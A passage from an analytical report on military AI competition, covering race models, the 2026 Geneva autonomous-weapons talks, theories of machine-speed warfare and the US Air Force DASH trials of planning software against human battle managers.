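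The risk of accidents can also create a dilemma where there was none. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a repeated game in which a player earns more in every round by developing AI unsafely. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. But unsafe play builds up a risk of disaster. Over a whole race, two unsafe players who escape disaster earn 68 points for every 59 that two safe players earn. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent, both would have done better to play safe, even though unsafe play still earns more in each round. A defence ministry that approves one small shortcut at a time could reach an outcome it would have rejected at the start.

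*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two states do better to pause than to race to superintelligence, if racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. In the model, when the rivals are evenly matched, there is little uncertainty about the technology and the winner takes the whole prize, racing is always better if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state should pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above that, each should pause whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If it keeps more than about 60 per cent, mutual restraint is stable even when a catastrophe does no harm beyond the loss of the prize.

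A drone that attacks the wrong truck does far less harm than a catastrophe on this scale. An accident could cause such a catastrophe by starting a war between nuclear powers, but the probability of that is presumably far below 15 per cent. Accidents alone are therefore a weaker reason for restraint with autonomous weapons than with superintelligence, so the size and duration of the winner's advantage matter more.

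### Competitors that trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an influential model of how competition erodes precautions. The model describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they thought it would also apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between zero and a maximum, μ. The team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every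 team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick.

When n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that slightly lowers its safety level s raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The danger rises with more competitors or more enmity, and falls with higher μ because a team gains less by skipping precautions.

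The table applies their formulas to a case with maximum enmity and μ equal to 2, where the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two competitors | Risk of disaster with five competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

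Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's progress can increase the danger, because a leader that sees its rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. Their model assumes that whatever teams know is correct, whereas governments often misjudge their rivals. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states competing to field a dangerous military technology. They found that the effect of such information depends on what states learn, because they compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close. They also found that races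 are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much better chance of victory.

Roussel and colleagues describe one situation with a large gap in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard gambles on overtaking it. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, by contrast, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up if the competitors are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is not very capable. Hegseth believes the United States leads. If he is right, these models suggest that it has more room for testing than a country level with its rival.

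Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, nobody has vague or partial information about capabilities, and the teams go straight to their final safety levels instead of reacting to one another over time. Two further simplifications matter more for armed forces. The model covers a single race, while armies compete for decades and the loser of one round can copy the winner. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. But a weapon that jamming defeats, or that attacks its own side, is of little use, and a commander who has seen it fail may leave it in storage. Reliability tests can therefore help a state field a working force sooner. Human approval of each attack fits the assumption better, since it takes time in every battle. The model gives a good reason why rivals might cut corners, but it can't be used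 to estimate how often they do.

### How long a lead would last

Some analysts expect an early lead in AI to grow. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the idea that speed itself provides security, the Center for a New American Security argued in a report that the first country to lead in AI gains compounding advantages that nobody can overcome. This seems doubtful for armed forces, because rivals have several ways to catch up.

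The simplest way for a rival to catch up is to copy. Once a weapon has worked in battle, rivals know which approach is worth funding, and they may be able to study the wreckage. Theft is even quicker. Katzke and Futerman note that key information leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. A modern spy might steal a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and so spare the rival much of the cost of developing it. Tighter security can reduce this risk, but it is expensive and may put off talented researchers. It may also concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could attack.

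The Congressional Research Service observed that the same techniques can recognise cats in online videos or militants in drone footage. A rival's army can therefore use much of what companies develop without spying. However, many commercial applications need significant changes before a military can use them, so the gap in weapons may close more slowly than the gap in the underlying models.

Katzke and Futerman think a lead would be decisive only if the new technology brought a sudden leap in military power and could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up. Cheap drones and targeting software have so far met neither condition, which weakens the argument for a desperate race. For the same reason, their case for restraint, which assumes that the winner could dominate everyone else, does not directly apply to autonomous weapons.

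Armies are harder to copy than equipment. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Expensive innovations spread to few countries. Innovations that need deep reorganisation can favour newcomers, because established forces have careers, budgets and habits to protect. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies made better use of it. Carriers needed money, new kinds of officers and years of practice, and few countries have built a comparable force since.

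By this theory, small drones should spread quickly, since almost any state can afford them. Armies that use them well should be rarer, because they have to train operators and repair crews, update software during a war and let junior units change their tactics without waiting for headquarters. If a lead lasts, it will probably come from practice at these tasks, so the United States has good reason to start exercises and trials early but not much reason to buy large numbers of a drone that may be obsolete in two years.

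The Pentagon's fear that any advantage would be fleeting is a limited argument for haste. If an American lead would last just a year, a Chinese one might be equally brief, so delaying a few months for testing would do little long-term harm. But a brief lead could still decide a war that started during it. The argument for speed is therefore strongest when leaders expect war soon, and weaker when they are preparing for decades of competition.

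### Agreed limits and the Geneva talks

An agreement can get two states out of a race, but it needs different provisions in each of the two small games. In the first, a state would cheat even if it were sure its rival would comply, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than the 1 point gained by cheating. In the second, neither state wants to cheat if the other complies, so reliable evidence of compliance may be enough.

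On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, took a small step towards limits on autonomous weapons. They agreed in Geneva that a group of government experts should draw up an international instrument on these weapons in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

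The American government prefers voluntary guidelines and says the existing laws of war already provide a framework. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) cites a senior diplomat who said the American position hardened during the six months before September. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. The Russian delegation also raised procedural objections in November that forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

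Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the draft committed governments to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord.

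IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours in September revising a report by the expert group. They removed a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and another that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. The Pentagon's own directive already requires realistic testing, so the Americans may have objected to the first requirement more because it created an international obligation than because they opposed reliability itself.

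None of this shows which game the governments think they are in. A state would oppose binding rules if it intended to race whatever its rival did, or if it wanted mutual restraint but expected its rival to cheat.

Cheating would be hard to detect because a remotely piloted drone and one that picks its own targets can look identical, and an operator could switch modes after the inspectors leave. Swissinfo reported that, some weeks before the November talks, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross could not confirm whether anyone had ever used autonomous weapons. If investigators struggle to establish this after an attack, inspectors will find it even harder beforehand. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspecting a superintelligence project because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. Autonomous weapons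 would be much harder to inspect on both counts, since they can use the same cameras, chips and image-recognition software as civilian drones.

Inspections could also backfire by revealing how close a rival is, which in the model of Armstrong and colleagues can make a race more dangerous. The most useful inspections would show whether a state is keeping the rules without exposing how good its weapons are. Records of how a weapon chose its targets, which the US Senate committee's draft bill would require, might help after a suspicious attack. But the accused government would have to hand them over, and the other side would have to believe nobody had altered them.

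A state can also protect itself without winning the race or trusting its rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends such a strategy for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Jammers, decoys and short-range interceptors would suit this approach. They alarm a rival less than attack drones do because they are of little use far from the place they protect.

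## The theory that machine-speed battle outruns human thought

Some American and Chinese theorists expect combat to become so fast that a force that waits for people to decide will always lose to one that doesn't. If they are right, the argument for moving quickly is much stronger. The idea predates today's AI. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Thomas Adams predicted that new weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct, and would create an environment too complex for them to direct. He also expected a flood of data to make it hard for anyone to intervene.

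The objections are nearly as old as the theory. *Doomed to Fail* (Gentry, 2002), published in the same journal a year after Adams's article, attacked America's "blind faith" in military technology. The journal reprinted Adams's article in 2011, when people were still piloting armed drones by remote control.

### Hyperwar

In July 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, published the article "On Hyperwar". The word had already been used to describe the Second World War, with its many simultaneous theatres, and they gave it a new meaning. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting* (Husain and Allen), an extract from their later book, defines hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the decision cycle, so a force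 responds almost at once.

Husain and Allen argue that people can make only so many decisions before they need rest, and that when tired they fall back on instinct. They cite research on hungry judges who decided appeals wrongly, though critics think the order of the cases explains much of the effect. Software doesn't tire, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware, which would give commanders a practically unlimited supply of decisions. They could gather sensors and weapons from many places, strike one point before the enemy could reinforce it, and scatter again. A small force that did this repeatedly might beat a much larger one. Logistics would be simpler too, because machines need energy and ammunition but no food or field hospitals. A drone that chooses its own actions can also keep fighting after jamming cuts it off from its pilot.

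In a C4ISRNET interview, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said AI would shrink the decision cycle "to nothingness" and a force with too much human control would suffer against a faster enemy. But he also warned that too little control, too soon, would put safety at risk. He thought people would still choose whether to start a war, and that firing a weapon might require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflicts.

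The two men later broadened the idea. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, they wrote that hyperwar comes from faster intelligence analysis and decision support as well as autonomous weapons. A force could therefore approach hyperwar while people still fired its weapons, which makes the forecast harder to refute. The editors of the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, write that AI and drones are already "compressing decision cycles". But people may still make the decisions in a shorter cycle.

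Allen was by then on SparkCognition's board, so both authors stood to gain if the Pentagon spent more on AI. Their argument may still be right, but it needs support from people with less of a financial stake in it.

### The battlefield singularity

Some PLA thinkers made a similar forecast. For *Battlefield Singularity*, a Center for a New American Security report, Kania (2017) surveyed Chinese-language plans, articles, patents and technical papers. She found that these thinkers expected "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons, to become too fast for the human mind to follow. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", supervising machines that did most of the fighting.

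Kania interpreted these writings cautiously. She found no official PLA strategy for AI and no consensus on taking people out of the loop, and she noted a tendency toward "perhaps irrational enthusiasm". PLA authors have written much more since, but her point about command habits is still useful. Senior PLA officers often distrust their subordinates and like to control units directly. Software that bypasses junior officers might appeal to them, but letting it make decisions would also mean giving up control. She therefore thought an early move to full autonomy was unlikely. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology work, expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

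Chinese and American theorists' forecasts partly reflect each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than two independent conclusions would be. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset Strategy and analysed Deep Green, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that aimed to predict the course of a battle and keep the enemy "firmly inside our decision cycle". Husain cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as a reason for the United States to invest.

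Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official who wrote the preface to Kania's report, brought the two ideas together in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. In an excerpt titled *Hyperwar*, he quotes Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, who wrote that the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power" once combat reaches the singularity. Scharre describes militaries gradually handing decisions to machines because each step helps them fight. He considers the result dangerous because people might lose the ability to limit or end a war.

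He thought this unlikely in the near or middle term, and put armies built around huge swarms decades away, if they came at all. Software has improved quickly since he wrote, so his timetable may be too slow. However, a military would still have to build thousands of drones and retrain its troops to use them, which may take longer than improving the software.

### Four claims in one theory

Theorists of machine-speed war usually claim that machines react faster than people, coordinate more units, absorb more data and devise better strategies. The evidence for each claim is different, and a force could have one of these advantages without the others.

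The claim that machines react faster than people has the best support, at least in narrow tasks. The Phalanx gun exists because a sailor may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. Scharre expects militaries to automate wherever shooting a split second earlier makes survival much more likely.

The argument about coordination rests on span of control, the number of units one commander can direct, which is usually three to five. If every commander directs four units, it takes five levels of command to control 1,024 fighters or vehicles. Software could in principle direct them all, with each one adjusting to the others. Scharre reserves the word "swarm" for this behaviour, and most mass drone attacks don't qualify because the drones fly separately towards their targets.

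Reaction and coordination would strain people in different ways. Suppose an officer needs 20 seconds to judge each threat. Ten officers can judge 30 threats a minute, so they would fall behind if 100 arrived every minute, but 34 officers could keep up. More officers can't help if a missile will hit in five seconds, because each judgement still takes 20. The term "singularity" fully fits only the missile case, since having too many threats to judge is partly a staffing problem.

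Using software to process more data can give people more time. Husain complained that militaries had plenty of sensors but still needed people to do a lot of "grunt work" to process what the sensors collected. If software does that work in a minute instead of an hour, a commander who has to act within two hours gains 59 minutes to think. Commanders can use that time to think or ask for more targets instead.

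The claim about better strategy is the weakest. Kania found that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, greatly impressed PLA thinkers, and one Chinese commentary called Go and warfare "quite similar". But the match showed only that a machine could find better moves in a game where the rules are fixed and players see the whole board. In war, somebody first has to decide what counts as winning. AlphaGo also did not win through speed, since each side had two hours of thinking time plus overtime. Experiments have since timed software against human planners, but producing a plan faster does not ensure that it serves the right aim.

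### When a faster decision matters

The benefit of a faster decision depends on how long the rest of the task takes. This table uses invented times to show the difference between two common tasks.

| Step | Long-range strike | Close defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 60 seconds | 1 second |
| Deciding | 120 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Flight of the weapon | 600 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Whole cycle | 780 seconds | 25 seconds |
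| Whole cycle with an automated decision | 662 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Time saved | About 15% | About 80% |

In the long-range strike, software cuts decision time from two minutes to two seconds, but the missile still has to fly for ten minutes. In close defence, software cuts decision time from 20 seconds to a tenth of a second and makes the whole cycle almost five times as fast. Even an instant decision saves only the time spent deciding, so machine speed matters most where deciding takes up most of the cycle.

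Saving a little time can still decide the outcome if there is a deadline. If a mobile missile launcher drives away after 720 seconds, a strike that takes 780 seconds misses it and one that takes 662 seconds hits it. The commander could also save those seconds by moving the attacking forces closer to the launcher or watching the roads it might take.

Faster weapons, like faster analysis, would make the time spent deciding a larger share of the cycle. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) made a similar argument about hypersonic missiles and swarms, which he expected to push people "behind the loop", trailing machines that have already acted. But he thought people would dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two.

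### How a fight could escalate before anyone intervened

Speed could also make a crisis harder to stop. Suppose two rivals each program software to answer any missile launch it detects by immediately firing twice as many missiles. With the automated times in the table, sensing and deciding take 62 seconds. If the first missile takes ten minutes to arrive, the two sides could launch nine more salvos before it lands, the last with 512 missiles. If people spent two minutes on each decision, there would be time for only three more salvos, the last with eight missiles. A long flight gives little protection here because both sides react to the launch rather than the explosion, and a sensor error mistaken for a launch could start the same exchange.

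The firing rule matters as much as the speed. If the software fired half as many missiles as it detected, an opening salvo of eight would lead to replies of four, two and one, and then stop. Real forces would also run out of missiles. The example shows how an aggressive rule leaves people little time to notice a mistake, but not how likely any government is to adopt one.

The closest historical precedent, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, was more cautious. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) describes it as a semi-automatic system built to launch nuclear missiles after a surprise attack. It could launch only if sensors detected nuclear explosions and all communications from Moscow had gone silent, so a false radar warning alone would not have been enough. Some analysts believe Russia still operates an upgraded version.

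People who worry about automated escalation often compare it to a stock-market flash crash. On 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by more than 5 per cent in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Trading programs had reacted to one another's sales and driven prices further down. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

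The comparison illustrates well how programs that each follow sensible rules can produce a result nobody wanted. But the crash ended because traders share an exchange that can stop everyone at once, and the exchange can also undo some of the damage. No one can pause both sides of a war or cancel the sinking of a ship. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studies military technology, argues more generally in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI succeeds with the help of institutions that may not exist in war.

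In other respects, people have more chances to step in during a war than in a market. A computer can place thousands of trading orders in a second at almost no cost, but launchers need reloading and ships need time to move. Cyberattacks and jamming are more like trading because they take almost no time to carry out.

A state can also install a safeguard without its rival's agreement, such as a limit on how many shots a weapon can fire before a person has to renew its permission. Directive 3000.09 already sets a similar limit on the time and area of an attack. Such limits would keep one side's software from returning fire indefinitely, though they wouldn't stop the enemy from firing.

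### Judgement, data and an enemy who adapts

In 2016 Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne argued in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that AI built for narrow tasks would leave strategy to humans. Software might find the best way to hold a bridge, but a person still has to decide whether holding it justifies going to war.

The most developed criticism comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, including how many civilian deaths would be too many. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the demand for judgement and good data, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

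They sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

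Goldfarb and Lindsay think combat usually combines poor data with difficult judgement. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they therefore expect wars with AI to bring "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy". Husain and Allen, by contrast, describe quick, coordinated strikes.

Goldfarb and Lindsay do allow for automation where people can specify their judgement in advance. A captain might decide before a battle that the ship's guns may fire at anything approaching faster than a certain speed from a certain direction. The guns can then apply that one decision many times, so it doesn't matter that human thought is slow. This is a good answer to the strongest form of the singularity argument, because people can control a fast battle by thinking before it begins. It works less well when the enemy does something the captain didn't foresee.

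Goldfarb and Lindsay expect intelligent opponents to corrupt the data that AI learns from, spread disinformation and attack the alliances and public support on which a war effort depends. Such tactics could make wars longer and less decisive. Bryant (2018) argues in *Surfing the Chaos* that false data in sensors and command systems can make commanders hesitate. If commanders learn that some of the information on their screens is false, they may spend the time that AI saved them checking its output.

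Even a correct prediction may not be enough to win. Bryant recalls that at the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, the French admiral Villeneuve had more ships than Nelson and had worked out Nelson's plan, but lost because his crews couldn't stop it.

The decision cycle itself may encourage people to value speed too much. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed it in the 1970s, and HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as among the most cited and debated ideas in modern military thought. Many who cite it treat it as a race to finish first, but acting sooner does not help a force that has misunderstood the situation. Boyd gave great importance to orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they see. Johnson's *Automating the OODA Loop* likewise stresses human perception and experience when a situation is new and uncertain.

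Jamming is a strong reason to let a single drone finish its mission without a pilot, but it weakens the hyperwar argument for swarms. A thousand drones have to exchange information to act together, and an enemy can jam those links too. The drones might then operate separately, with some attacking the same target. Husain and Allen want to put much of the software on board the drones, which would reduce this problem but wouldn't achieve the "perfect coordination" they promise.

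Their claim about logistics is doubtful as well. Machines don't need food, but they need batteries, spare parts and people to repair them. Faster decisions can also use up supplies faster. Suppose a ship with 40 interceptors fires one in each cycle of the close-defence example. Its supply lasts almost 17 minutes if people make the decisions, but less than three and a half if software does. The ship may stop more missiles in that time, but it will have no interceptors left for the next attack.

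Similar forecasts have also been premature. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, notes that analysts in the 1960s expected human performance to matter much less in combat. American planners thought guided missiles would make dogfights obsolete, and early F-4 Phantom fighters carried no built-in gun. The missiles often missed over Vietnam, and in 1969 the US Navy opened its Topgun school to teach pilots to dogfight. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, offers a reason for such mistakes in the Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026): nobody has the new technology yet, so its supporters can describe the benefits and skip the difficulties. Past failures don't prove that this forecast will fail too, especially since guided missiles did eventually dominate air combat.

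### Whether the side that keeps people in the loop loses

Supporters of faster automation can reply that a military can't set the pace of battle alone. If one side requires human approval and the other doesn't, the slower side may lose before its careful judgement can help. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes this argument for a specific class of decisions. The case is easiest to accept in cyber defence, where competitive pressure is strong and a mistake compromises a network rather than destroying a building.

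The argument that machine-speed battle outruns human thought is persuasive in narrow cases, but much less so for war as a whole. Having people in the loop makes a side lose only if their decisions take up much of the time between detecting a target and hitting it, the time saved by removing them would change the result, and the faster side's errors do not cancel its advantage. Close missile defence may meet all three conditions. A long-range strike on a bridge fails the first two, because the missile's flight takes most of the time and a two-minute delay would not change the result. People can also supervise the system and intervene if needed, or set its rules beforehand, so a military can act faster without giving up human control altogether.

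Another reply is that the critics underestimated AI. In 2020, when most military AI recognised patterns, Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that machines did not understand why their predictions mattered. General-purpose models now compare options, explain trade-offs and revise plans, which looks more like judgement than labelling photographs does. US Marine Corps doctrine, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation". That objection is weaker against a model that can discuss the political consequences of a strike than against earlier pattern-recognition systems.

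Zweibelson goes further, pointing out that the ethical case for keeping people in the loop assumes they have better judgement than machines, which may stop being true. But even a very capable model would have to get its goals from somewhere, and an enemy would still try to deceive it. Better AI weakens the critics' claim that machines can't exercise judgement, but it has less effect on their points about bad data and supply.

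Some supporters of speed have moved closer to the critics on safety. Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, still expected automation to minimise human control over most decisions, but they called for safer AI that was easier to understand. Scharre (2026) thinks the Pentagon's January strategy was right to focus on speed and that the processes for making sure AI works properly "will need to catch up". A military that followed both parts of his advice would buy and test AI quickly but wait for the test results before relying on it.

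Whether to keep a human check then depends on how much harm the delay causes and how much the check prevents. Suppose a check stops a wrongful attack in one of every 200 decisions but lets a real target escape in one of every 20. The check is worth keeping only if a wrongful attack is more than ten times as bad as an escaped target. Commanders probably have to remove the check when the target is a missile about to hit a ship with 300 people aboard. They have little reason to remove it for a parked truck that might belong to a farmer if they can find the truck again tomorrow.

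## Experiments that set machines against human planners and pilots

In 2025 the US Air Force timed software against military planners in three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Planning was much faster with software each time, and in the last trial the best program also made far fewer mistakes than people did. These trials are the most direct public test of the claim that machines can plan better than a human staff. In other experiments, software has flown against fighter pilots, language models have played governments in simulated crises, and researchers have measured how often people accept a machine's bad advice.

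### The DASH trials

Each trial ran for about two weeks in Las Vegas, in unclassified offices so that companies and allied officers could take part. Programmers worked alongside battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and built software to help them with one kind of decision.

| Trial | Decision tested | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about something on the battlefield | Baseline for comparison | Seven times as fast, with a similar error rate |
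| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use on a known target | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds, officially as accurate |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | How to carry out and support an operation | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

In DASH 1, four company teams and one military team wrote software for American and Canadian battle managers. The software had to work out which actions, from attack to rescue or resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable. According to Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official Air Force account, the battle managers handled one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The software answered more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three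 times as many valid answers. Because everyone worked unaided first, practice may explain some of the improvement, though it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain. The Air Force could have ruled out practice by having half the crews start with the software.

Six company teams and one military team took part in DASH 2. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software responded in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human teams, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour.

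Nobody could read 6,000 options in an hour, since checking them at ten seconds each would take almost 17 hours. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, and at that rate 1,800 of the 6,000 would be wrong. The organisers thought a single adjustment would have raised its score above 90 per cent. They may be right, but programmers can usually fix answers they know are wrong, so the adjusted tool would need testing on new problems.

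Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the trials, gave reporters a more cautious account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quoted him as saying that the fast plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. This mistake is harder to spot than an absurd plan, because the planner has to know the weapon. Claude attributed such mistakes to the short development time and expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future". His account is compatible with the official one, because the software could be as accurate as human planners and still often produce bad plans if the humans did too.

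DASH 3 suggests that they were, at least on hard problems. Six company teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged. Others were stranger, such as investigating an unusual radio signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Plans also had to cover supporting tasks, such as refuelling a bomber and suppressing the air defences on its route.

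Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) reports that 97 per cent of the best software's options were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those that people produced in about 19 minutes. The Air Force described the software as "up to 90% faster", which would mean it took almost two minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said it took less than one. The two figures may come from different measurements.

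### How much weight the DASH results can bear

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons for the poor human score. The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training and deliberately put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and cyberattacks. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to work without their usual classified networks and data.

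People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Unlike the software, people forgot or misremembered parts of it. But the company behind the 97 per cent score had standardised the data and adjusted the spreadsheets beforehand. A real headquarters would also have to prepare its data, using reports that keep changing and may contradict each other. The times of 19 minutes and "under a minute" therefore leave out some of the work.

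Judging the software by its best tool also overstates its performance. If six equally good tools each wrote 33 plans, and every plan had an 85 per cent chance of being viable, the best of the six would typically score about 93 per cent through luck alone. The official account gives no scores for the weaker tools, and it compares the best tool with people's typical performance. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with typical human performance.

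Neither Henley nor Ohlund gave the number of operators or plans, but this matters less than it might because the gap is so large. If people had written only 25 plans and 12 were viable, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 66 per cent, still well below the software's 97. Who judged the plans, and how, matters more. The Air Force evaluated them itself, but the accounts do not identify the judges, define "viable" or state whether the judges knew which plans came from software. A judge who expects the software to do well may judge its plans more leniently.

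The accounts also describe no opponent who jammed the networks, planted false data or changed his plans in response. Staff announced airfield closures and weather delays themselves because the simulation could not fully include weather, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't show how well the tools would have handled it on their own. The software had mishandled clouds in DASH 2.

Later trials made the problems more realistic but produced fewer useful numbers. In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions, so one company's list of possible actions could feed into another's choice of weapons and a third's full plan. An Air Force captain said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026) that his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take. The account gives no viability rate, and the operators who judged the software were also helping to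 improve it.

The next trial used problems with no perfect answer. In Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, Henley dates it to July 2026 and says the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working. That is a much better test of judgement, but she reports no speeds or accuracy rates.

All of these tools are decision-support systems. Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that the Air Force was learning to tell a person "in" the loop from one "on" it. But he described "on the loop" as the computer ranking the options and a person making the final decision, which most soldiers and lawyers would call "in the loop". He also said that none of the six company tools was ready for use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Saving 18 minutes on this step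 won't change much if the other 12 take hours.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

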